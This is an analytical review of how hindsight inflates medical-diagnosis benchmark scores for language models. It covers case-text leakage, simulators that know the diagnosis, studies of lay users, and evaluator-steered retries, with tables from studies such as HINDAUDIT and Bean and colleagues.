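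In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built SDBench from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In early trials, their gatekeeper model answered "Not Available" when a test did not appear in the published case. They noticed that the tested model could infer from this reply that it was on the wrong track, so they had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the case. Physicians then reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight, and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

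Nori and colleagues state that the gatekeeper removes the hindsight bias found in educational write-ups. It does withhold findings until the tested model requests them, but the physicians' review could easily have missed invented results that each look reasonable but together fit the disease too well. The opening summaries may also reflect hindsight. One summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and cloudy patches on his chest images, and gives only one blood value, a hematocrit of 56.9%. A hospital would have measured many others, and whoever chose that one presumably knew the diagnosis.

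MIMIC-CDM, the test of abdominal diseases in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, uses only recorded results, so none are invented. The three models that completed the full task were 11 to 13 points less accurate when they had to request this information than when they received it all at the start. But using recorded results does not remove hindsight from the opening history, which must come from a later document because MIMIC-IV contains no doctor's note from the time of arrival.

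### Deleting the name of the disease

The usual safeguard is to search the case text for the diagnosis. *MMRareBench* (2026), a benchmark of rare diseases, is a thorough example. It removes the title, abstract and conclusion of each source document and, in the diagnostic task, masks figure and table captions. It also replaces the disease's name and listed synonyms with a placeholder. Automated checks for leaked answers and technical faults then discard about 30% of the candidate questions.

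Qiu and colleagues used a language model to filter out case texts that directly stated the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues recreated this filter with a smaller model, it rejected 34.6% of the case texts. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a word from a list of diagnosis terms, though some of these words may have referred to an earlier illness with a similar name.

Even a perfect filter would leave descriptions that amount to the diagnosis. In MIMIC-CDM, 791 of the 957 radiology reports on patients with appendicitis state that the appendix is dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid, so masking the word "appendicitis" hardly disguises these cases. This clue is fair when a model requests a scan, because the model should receive what the scan showed. It would be unfair to include the same kind of description in the opening case text if nobody had established it when the patient arrived.

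### The HINDAUDIT study

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues published HINDAUDIT, a study of how much each step in building a benchmark adds. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering 50 common diagnostic groups such as heart failure and intestinal obstruction. They left out injuries, mental disorders, transfers from elsewhere and patients whose diagnosis seemed to have been known before admission. They then examined three channels through which hindsight could reach the tested model:

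- the final diagnosis given to the simulator
- the discharge history given to the simulator
- the case text given to the tested model itself.

They compared four versions of the case text for the same 1,053 patients. The shortest gave only the patient's sex and main complaint. The arrival record gave the patient's sex, the emergency department's triage notes (main complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), allergies, past illnesses and family history. A language model wrote the benchmark-style summary following Qiu and colleagues' instructions, and the summary had passed their filter. The discharge history was the part of the discharge summary before the physical examination.

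Four open models each read one description at a time and ranked the 50 diagnostic groups. The table shows the percentage of descriptions for which they ranked the correct group first, which would be 2% by guessing.

| Model | Sex and complaint | Arrival record | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.5 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
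| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Average | 25.2 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 45.3 |

Accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the summary than with the arrival record, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history (calculated before rounding). Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers added later, gained 16.7 and 22.1 points. The models did no better with the arrival record than with the patient's sex and complaint alone, so blood pressure, past illnesses and other details seem to have been of little use to them.

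### Whether the gap is real

Zhu and colleagues registered the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for success before most of their main tests. Six registered tests failed, five about simulators and one about summaries. The researchers found the gap in the table afterwards, while exploring the data, so it could be a fluke.

The failed test of summaries is not evidence against the gap, because its measure was flawed. The test used two simple classifiers that diagnose patients by counting words, one trained on summaries and the other on main complaints. It compared the average probability each gave to the correct diagnostic group, which was 0.192 for summaries and 0.190 for complaints. But the summary classifier ranked the correct group first in 49.1% of cases, compared with 35.7% for the complaint classifier. The summary classifier was right more often without giving the correct group a higher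 average probability because it spread its probability over too many groups.

Zhu and colleagues then registered a replication on 1,091 other patients. Both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. They were 11.1 points for summaries and 18.1 for discharge histories, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the registration was internal, and the patients came from the same hospital, so the replication does not show that the gaps would be as large elsewhere.

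The table compares the original gaps with those from the replication and three other checks.

| Condition | Summary minus arrival record (points) | Discharge history minus arrival record (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison, four models | 14.2 | 19.8 |
| Registered replication | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Diagnosis terms deleted from every text | 14.8 | 20.3 |
| Arrival record rewritten as a narrative, five models | 13.2 | 18.8 |
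| Different prompt, Qwen2.5-14B only | 10.0 | 7.1 |

Deleting diagnosis terms lowered every score by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps as wide as before. The narrative check tested whether models simply score higher on prose than on a list of triage data. The model that had written the summaries rewrote the arrival records in the same style, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The rewritten records were not matched to the summaries in length or amount of information.

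The different prompt had a larger effect. It listed the 50 groups before the case and did not tell the model to act as an emergency physician. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on discharge histories fell from 45.1% to 26.2%, so the 19.8-point gap depends heavily on the prompt. The gap for summaries changed less.

### Which words give the diagnosis away

Zhu and colleagues also deleted classes of words from the summaries and retrained the word-counting classifier. Removing any one class (words for diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital stay or past history) changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. With all five removed, it was still right 49.9% of the time. The most useful words mostly described symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for a blocked intestine.

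An invented patient illustrates the problem. The arrival record of a 68-year-old woman lists weakness as her complaint, with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary written from her discharge record mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. These details make bleeding in the gut easy to diagnose, but the summary doesn't name it, so it would pass a filter that searches for the diagnosis by name. A reader of the summary couldn't tell whether she told the first doctor about her stools as soon as anyone asked, or whether the detail was recorded only because somebody who knew about the bleeding thought it worth including.

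Masking diagnosis terms can create a new clue to the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the terms with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the classifier's accuracy on summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably reveal how often the original text named the disease, which differs between diseases. The language models gained almost nothing, but a score from a classifier trained on masked text could be misleading.

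### Treatments as clues to rare diseases

A treatment can identify a disease as clearly as a symptom can. According to Zhu and colleagues, *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (2026), by Jian Yang, Peilin Liu and colleagues, showed that models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in retrospective case descriptions.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, which tested their model on 4,306 hospital records of rare diseases. The model ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when given the full record and 19.2% when given a list of symptoms and signs that a program had extracted. In a typical correct diagnosis, 23.1% of the features in the model's reasoning had no equivalent in the standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs. Overall, 23.0% of such features were treatments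 and procedures, such as sildenafil, a drug that doctors commonly prescribe for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

Yang, Huang and colleagues regard such clues as a strength of using the full record. That is fair if the patient was already taking sildenafil on arrival, but if doctors prescribed it after making the diagnosis, the prescription reveals their conclusion to the model. The percentages do not distinguish these cases. The 49-point difference does not measure hindsight, because the extracted list also omitted scans, laboratory results and the course of the illness.

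The model identified the disease from the main complaint alone in 47.5% of cases, which is remarkably high for rare diseases. Some of these patients may have already known their diagnosis and named it when they came back for treatment. The model had also trained on records from the same hospitals, which could explain part of the figure.

### Simulators that know the answer

To test the simulators, Zhu and colleagues trained statistical classifiers, which they call judges, to measure how strongly a set of laboratory results points to a disease. They trained the judges only on real results, because a judge trained on simulated results might have learned to recognise patterns specific to a simulator. The main judge used the 300 most common laboratory items. The simulators generated patients' results from the discharge history with the final diagnosis, from the history alone, or from only the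 patient's sex and main complaint.

Adding the diagnosis to the history made almost no difference. The largest effect was a 1.4-point rise in the judge's accuracy, in a small simulator the researchers trained themselves. There was no measurable effect in the prompted gatekeepers. Simulated results did not point to the disease more strongly than real ones in any of the registered tests.

But the history alone already reveals much about the diagnosis. The word-counting classifier identified the right group from the history in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a judge that used all the real examination results. Adding the diagnosis therefore gives a simulator that has the history little new information, so the comparison with the patient's sex and complaint is more informative about hindsight as a whole. The judge's probability for the correct group was 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher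 with the history and diagnosis than with the sex and complaint, a small but consistent effect.

The type of simulator mattered more. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much of the diagnostic signal in real results survived in simulated ones:

signal retained = (*p*<sub>simulated</sub> − 1/50) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − 1/50),

where *p* is the average probability the judge gives to the correct group and 1/50 is what guessing would give. If a judge gave the correct group 22% on real results and 6% on simulated ones, for example, the simulator would have retained 4/20, or 20%. By this measure, general-purpose models prompted to act as gatekeepers retained 16% to 32% of the signal, and DiagGym, which had trained on real records, retained 72%. A more flexible judge found 43% to 62% in the gatekeepers' results, so the exact loss is uncertain, but both judges ranked DiagGym higher.

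A weaker signal for the judge does not necessarily lower the score of a model that orders tests. The first such model that Zhu and colleagues tried was right in 20.7% of cases with real laboratory results, 19.3% with a gatekeeper's results and 19.6% with no results. It used the results so little that testing it could not have shown whether the simulator mattered.

They therefore used a stronger model and looked at 175 patients with conditions usually diagnosed by blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure. The model was 4.0 points more accurate with real test results than with none. It gained another 1.7 points, which could be chance, when the results came from a gatekeeper that had the history and diagnosis. With the gatekeeper's results, the correct group also appeared among the model's top five answers 8.0 points more often than with real results. When the gatekeeper had only the sex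 and complaint, the model was 4.0 points less accurate than when the gatekeeper had the full file. These are exploratory results from a small sample, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

A likely explanation is that the gatekeeper made patients too typical. Real patients often have a normal result where their disease usually produces an abnormal one. The gatekeeper replaced 61% of these normal results with the usual abnormal ones when it had the history and diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. A few textbook values could help a model that looks for them, even if the other results are less realistic and mislead a judge that uses 300 items.

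Here too the history seems to matter more than the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues ran three other gatekeepers with the history alone. Adding the history to the sex and complaint raised the share of corrected exceptions by 5 to 12 percentage points, while then adding the diagnosis raised it by only 2 to 3. Withholding the diagnosis from a simulator would therefore help little if the simulator still had the discharge history.

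These results cover only laboratory tests. A scan report is free text, so a gatekeeper that has been told about a blood clot can give clues to it in many more ways than it can with a potassium value. Zhu and colleagues also did not test o4-mini, the gatekeeper model in SDBench.

### Models that can order tests

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, letting models request examinations did not fully make up for a poor case text. Six open models could each request up to eight examinations and received the real results. Their accuracy still averaged only 30.7% when they started from the arrival record, compared with 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

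Four of the six models were also in the original comparison, where they could not order tests. When they could, their average gain from the summary fell from 14.2 points to about 7.5, and their gain from the discharge history fell from 19.8 to about 13. Tests therefore seem to replace roughly half of what the summary adds, though the two experiments also used different prompts. The two models that did best with the arrival record, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4, gained least from the summary.

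The six models ranked almost the same on the arrival record and the summary. Of the 15 pairs of models, only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B swapped places, so Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. An evaluator would get nearly the same ranking of these models from either text, but could get very different estimates of how often a model would be right about a new patient.

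Comparisons between models and people are less certain. In SDBench, physicians averaged 20% accuracy and OpenAI's o3 model 78.6%. Both got the same hints from the opening summaries and the gatekeeper, but a model that has read thousands of published cases may be better than a physician at using them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, because they compared models only with one another.

### How much of the gap is hindsight?

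Zhu and colleagues call the gaps an upper bound on hindsight, because the arrival record lacks the conversation a doctor has with the patient at the bedside. Suppose a doctor had written down that conversation before anyone knew the diagnosis. The 14.2-point gap would then divide into two parts:

- accuracy from the doctor's note minus accuracy from the arrival record
- accuracy from the summary minus accuracy from the doctor's note.

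The first part is ordinary information that any competent doctor would have obtained, and only the second could be hindsight. Without such a note, the study can measure only the two combined.

The first part could be large. The summary helped most with intestinal obstruction (48 points), abdominal hernia (45) and stroke caused by a blocked artery (34). A patient with a hernia can often point to the bulge, and one with a blocked intestine can report not passing gas since the day before, so a doctor could have recorded either fact within minutes. The text might also reflect later results, since Zhu and colleagues point out that imaging or a procedure usually confirms these three conditions. The summary gave no advantage for nausea, headache or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint is practically the diagnosis.

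The arrival record also contained less than it could have, which widens the gap for reasons other than hindsight. Its main complaint was briefer than the one in the discharge summary, it left out the patient's current medicines, and the database's makers had removed the social history to protect privacy.

The arrival record may also contain hindsight. Its allergies, past illnesses and family history came from the discharge summary, so an author who knew the diagnosis may have selected them, and 32% of the arrival records contained a diagnosis term. If that raised accuracy, the gap would understate the effect of hindsight, and the upper bound would not be strict. Any such increase is probably small, since the models did just as well with only the sex and complaint.

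The figures also may not apply to stronger models. Zhu and colleagues kept all patient text on their own server, so they used only open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters. A more capable model might narrow the gap by inferring more from a sparse arrival record, or widen it by noticing more of the hints in a summary.

Some newer tests control when information becomes available. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses 188 complex respiratory cases that reveal their evidence in three stages: the initial presentation, the examination results and the later confirmation. A model at the first stage cannot see a biopsy from the third, but the person who chose and worded the first-stage facts may have known what the biopsy showed.

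## What happens when the person describing the case does not know the diagnosis?

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually do not know the diagnosis, so it cannot influence what they write. If models do much worse with these people than with written cases, one possible reason is that the case writers' knowledge of the diagnosis shaped their descriptions. There are several other possible reasons, and the largest study of the question was not designed to distinguish between them.

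### Ten scenarios and 1,298 participants

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios that described an illness as if it were their own. Three doctors drafted the ten scenarios from official British guidance on common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario suggested, and their combined lists became the reference answers for diagnosis.

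In every scenario, those lists included the condition the drafters had started from. Bean and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts were clear. One would also expect this result because the drafters had a condition in mind from the first draft, even though they added details about the patient's life that the diagnosis did not require.

Three groups of participants each consulted a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

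When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and asked the same questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who had consulted the models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a model as for those with one.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported this as a drop in the chatbots' accuracy from 95% to less than 35%. But the lower figure measures what participants wrote down afterwards, which did not always match the model's answer. The conversations themselves are a fairer test of how a layperson's description affects a model. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which a relevant condition came up.

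| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 17.6 |

On average, the models lost about 26 points in conversation. At least another 34 points, more than half of the total fall, were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the reference list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so participants chose hardly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. Little of this later loss can come from how participants described the case, although a clearer description might have led the model to give a firmer answer.

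Even the 26 points do not measure the effect of the description alone. The researchers asked the models for every relevant condition, while participants could ask whatever they liked, and several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But a condition counted if it came up anywhere in the conversation, so a long exchange gave the model several chances.

### Why the descriptions fell short

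Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Lay wording probably explains little of the loss, because the scenarios were already in everyday language and the models did very well on them. Singh and colleagues found that scores fell by about 10 points when a language model retold exam cases in patients' voices, but those cases were originally in clinical prose. Participants may still have made the scenarios vaguer when they paraphrased them.

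Missing facts are a more likely cause, and low effort could explain many of them. Participants received £2.25 each and were not ill, and one seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) found that answers to very short, uninformative prompts were less valid. Someone who is ill has more reason to be thorough, though pain and worry could make their description worse in other ways.

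Not knowing the diagnosis could have caused the same omissions. One scenario concerned a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden, severe headache. A participant who knew the diagnosis would have made sure to say how suddenly the headache began. Knowing the answer would also have helped participants leave out distracting details. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a term that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other.

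People can leave out facts because they don't know the diagnosis, have no medical training or are careless, and counting incomplete messages cannot show which. A doctor who did not know about the bleed would probably still have mentioned the sudden onset, and a layperson who knew about the bleed might have mentioned it too. The participants had no medical training and did not know the diagnosis, and the study had no group with only one of these two advantages.

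The participants also worked from a text written with hindsight. The doctors who drafted it chose the symptoms with a condition in mind, and participants who repeated those symptoms passed that selection on to the model. A real patient has to choose from everything they noticed over days or weeks. The study therefore removed hindsight only from the last step, describing the case to the model. Removing it from every step could have a larger effect than the one included in the 26 points.

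The conversations with the three models also took place between August and October 2024. A current model might be better at asking for what a user has left out, which would reduce the loss whatever its cause. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

### Simulated users who do better than people

Many researchers use a language model in place of human users because it is cheaper and makes tests easier to repeat. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten scenarios, using GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. They told it to use lay language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of its final answers, far more often than the human participants did.

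Neither the people nor the simulated patients were told the diagnosis, so hindsight does not readily explain why the people did worse. The simulated patients may have been more diligent, or they may have drawn on GPT-4o's medical knowledge, which telling it to behave like a layperson does not remove. When GPT-4o received the same scenarios directly, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so it could often have worked out which symptoms mattered.

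The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Their scores for naming conditions showed no relationship with the human scores across scenarios. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while people's choices varied much more.

Some newer simulators are designed to reproduce incomplete accounts. *MTDiag* (2026) uses a model trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, so that its patients hedge and leave things out as lay users do. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), simulated lay users disclose minimal, partial or full information in their first message. Annotations of real health conversations informed the probability of each level. These simulators may come closer to how much people leave out, but they cannot show how much of it the same people would have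 included if they had known the diagnosis.

### Patients who communicate badly

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) changed how simulated patients communicated without giving any of them the diagnosis. Llama-3.1-70B played patients from 300 records, some synthetic and some from a real emergency department. A "clean" patient remembered exact dates, used correct medical terms and answered openly. A "noisy" patient had two of six barriers to communication: poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety, rambling, reluctance to disclose embarrassing facts, and attachment to a diagnosis found online. A program compared each reply with the patient's record and sent back any that contained invented facts.

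Seven open models played the doctor, and all were less accurate with noisy patients. The most accurate, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the least accurate, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.7 points with one barrier, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three.

The clean patients did not know the diagnosis either, so hindsight cannot explain these losses. Poor communication alone can evidently lower a model's score by 15 to 25 points, nearly as much as the 26 points the models lost in Bean and colleagues' conversations. It could therefore explain that loss without hindsight, but the match may be a coincidence. Mansouri and colleagues chose how severe to make the barriers. They settled on two because one seemed too easy and three began to sound unnatural, and did not base the number on a count of barriers in real patients. The clean patient, who says "epigastric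 pain" instead of "stomach ache", is also more articulate than most people, which widens the gap.

The wrong diagnoses suggest where hindsight might still matter. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of them to tangents that misled the model, 38.2% to colloquial terms that the model failed to clarify, and 18.2% to diagnosing too soon. In their example of a tangent, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a recent family trip, and the model pursues infections caught while travelling. A writer who knew the patient had ordinary pneumonia could safely leave the trip out of a summary, but a careful doctor who did not know the diagnosis might well keep it, because travel can matter when someone has a cough and a fever.

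### Partial information in professional wording

Models also have trouble when part of the case is missing from a well-written account. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all newer than those in Bean and colleagues' study. Each case appeared in steps. The models first had to select the differential diagnosis, meaning all the diseases that could explain the early findings, and later choose tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

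The models failed most often on the differential diagnosis, with failure rates that often exceeded 80%, and least often on the final diagnosis. Those failure rates sound worse than they are. A model failed a question unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right only

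0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

of the time, a failure rate of 80%. In Rao and colleagues' regression analysis of accuracy, the differential diagnosis came out about 21 points below the final diagnosis, a much less dramatic gap. They also left optional reasoning settings switched off, so the models could probably have done better.

Missing information may explain part of the 21 points, but listing every plausible disease is also a different task from naming the right one. The cases are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Most importantly, medical experts wrote even the first step of each case for teaching, presumably with the diagnosis in mind. The experiment limits the information the model gets at each step, but it does not show how a model would do with an early description by someone who was still unsure of the diagnosis.

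### Experts who do not know the answer

No published study appears to have measured hindsight inflation by comparing prompts written by clinicians who know the diagnosis with prompts written for the same cases by equally trained clinicians who don't. HINDAUDIT compared kinds of case text rather than writers. Other studies compared experts with less expert users and, with one possible exception, kept the answer from both groups.

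In *Influence of medical educational background on the diagnostic quality of ChatGPT‐4 responses* (2025), Gilardi, Ballabio and colleagues asked five medical students, five residents and five specialists to summarise the same five difficult cases for ChatGPT-4. The researchers had removed the diagnoses from the cases, and they added the same request for the five most likely diagnoses to every summary. Three physicians scored each reply by how high it ranked the correct diagnosis. The odds of a better score were 2.33 times as high for residents as for students (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 4.28). For specialists, the ratio was 1.42, a difference that could be due to chance.

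That interval is probably too narrow. The three physicians agreed almost perfectly on the ranking, but the analysis seems to have treated their scores as separate observations, turning 75 replies into 225 data points. It also ignored differences between writers within each group. ChatGPT-4 performed poorly throughout, and in one case it never listed the right diagnosis for any writer.

When the model ranked the right diagnosis first or second, the writer had usually submitted a short, focused summary. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that these writers had picked out the most relevant facts or already strongly suspected the diagnosis. An expert who doesn't know the diagnosis but guesses well can therefore write a prompt much like one from someone who knows it. A test that attributed all the benefit of such a prompt to hindsight would overstate how much hindsight inflates the results.

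The effects of expertise and hindsight can be hard to separate. In *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Jungmann, Klan and colleagues, 2019), two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople entered 20 textbook cases into Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests diagnoses. For the 12 adult cases, the app matched the textbook diagnosis an average of 9.5 times for the psychotherapists, 7 for the students and 7.5 for the laypeople. The texts did not name the diagnoses, but one of the psychotherapists was the study's first author. If she helped select the cases, she may have known the answers, and her entries would then reflect hindsight as well as training. With two people per group, her results alone could have produced much of the difference.

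Patients arriving at a hospital describe their symptoms before anyone has made a diagnosis, so knowing the answer cannot influence their descriptions. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, 30 emergency patients entered their own symptoms into Ada. The app's first suggestion matched a diagnosis the hospital later made in 30% of cases. Three physicians who worked from the same entries averaged 47%, so the entries seem to have lacked information that even trained readers needed. The study did not include entries written by people who knew the diagnosis for comparison, and Ada's results may not apply to a language model.

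Doctors may also fail to get the most out of a model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. As with Bean and colleagues' participants, some of the benefit may have been lost after the model replied.

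The table arranges the writers in two of these studies by what they knew.

| Writer | Knew the diagnosis | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Doctors who drafted the scenarios for Bean and colleagues | Residents and specialists in the study by Gilardi and colleagues |
| Layperson | Neither study | Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues |

The two cells in the top row come from studies with different cases, models and scoring, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much hindsight inflates scores. Bean and colleagues compared diagonal cells, doctors who knew the condition and laypeople who did not, so their comparison combines the effects of training and hindsight. Separating these effects would take an experiment that gives the same intake sheets to clinicians who know the diagnosis and clinicians who do not.

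## Can follow-up prompts steer a model to the right answer?

An evaluator whose first prompt gives no hint of the answer can still steer the model to it by choosing when to ask again. Suppose a doctor who knows that a woman has Addison's disease copies her whole intake sheet into the prompt. The model answers "gastritis", and the doctor asks it to think again. It answers "peptic ulcer", and the doctor asks once more. When it answers "Addison's disease", the doctor stops and records a success. A doctor who didn't know the diagnosis would have had no reason to stop at the third answer rather than the first.

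### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described the general problem in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces plausible guesses and cannot reliably tell which of them are right.
2. The person prompting the model knows the right answer, or can recognise it.
3. That person prompts again after a wrong guess and stops after a right one.
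4. The person's knowledge therefore determines which guess becomes the final answer.
5. Observers nevertheless credit the final answer to the model.

Kambhampati calls this the Clever Hans effect, after the horse that stopped tapping when its questioner's head moved, and adds that the person may steer the model unintentionally. The column applies the argument to chain-of-thought prompting, which usually means asking a model to write out its reasoning. A revised version of the column, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), applies it to people who prompt a model repeatedly. The argument fits repeated prompting better, because a single request to reason step by step, made before the model has answered, can't reveal whether an answer is right.

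The first premise is the most disputed. To support it, Kambhampati reports that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and did far worse when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. The disguise did not hinder ordinary planning programs. He concludes that models retrieve approximate memories and do not reason in the usual sense.

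The argument about credit does not depend on such a strong premise. A model that reasons its way to the right answer on 70% of questions still gets 30% wrong, and an evaluator who asks again only about those will raise its score. The first premise affects the size of the effect. If a model could find all its own mistakes when asked to check its work, the evaluator's knowledge would add nothing.

Kambhampati also suggests asking whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompt, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompt adds knowledge about the problem or only tells the model to try again. Even a bare "try again" can raise a score considerably.

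### The arithmetic of trying again

Consider a program that guesses at random on questions with four options. With one try, it is right 25% of the time. Now suppose an evaluator who knows the answers says "try again" after each wrong guess, up to twice. If the guesses are independent, the program fails only when it misses three times in a row, so its score is

1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64 ≈ 57.8%.

A model that guesses on four-option questions and never repeats an option will score 75% on average with three tries, and 100% with a fourth. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that even a very simple program can solve a question with *n* options after *n* − 1 criticisms by not repeating an answer.

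An evaluator who doesn't know the answers could also ask for two more guesses, but would have to do so every time and count the last guess. The program would then score 25%, as before. The extra 33 or 50 percentage points come entirely from the evaluator's knowledge.

If a model is right with probability *p* on each independent try, its score after up to *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Applying this formula to average accuracy overestimates the gain from extra tries when some questions are much harder than others. For example, a model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has an average accuracy of 50%. The formula predicts a score of 87.5% after three tries, but the model would stay at 50% however many tries it got.

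Retries also help less when there are more possible answers. A diagnosis could be any of hundreds of diseases, but a model might choose among only a dozen for a patient who is vomiting. If it picked from those at random without repeats, three tries would raise its chance of success from 8% to 25%.

### Experiments with oracle feedback

In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the gains in two of these papers to oracle feedback. In both, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

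Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice. When the correct answers were available (oracle feedback), a program stopped the process as soon as the model's answer was right. Without them, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

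| Model and test | First answer | With oracle feedback | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose when models revised their answers with oracle feedback and fell when they revised without it. The feedback gives the model more tries at the questions it got wrong and prevents it from changing answers that were already right. The second benefit mattered most for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where revision without oracle feedback cut accuracy almost in half. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards other options that seemed relevant.

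Random guessing on retries can explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Trying two of them at random would correct half of the errors and raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would have reached 91%, but it got only 85.5%, probably because it often repeated its first answer. Random guessing cannot explain the gains on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers with no options to choose from.

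Stechly and colleagues tested Kambhampati's argument more directly. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may have the same colour. The other two were Blocksworld and a version of it with disguised names. A program that could check any proposed solution replaced the person who can tell right answers from wrong ones. It checked GPT-4's answers for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

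| Task | One try | Model criticises itself | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh tries, checker chooses | 15 tries, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

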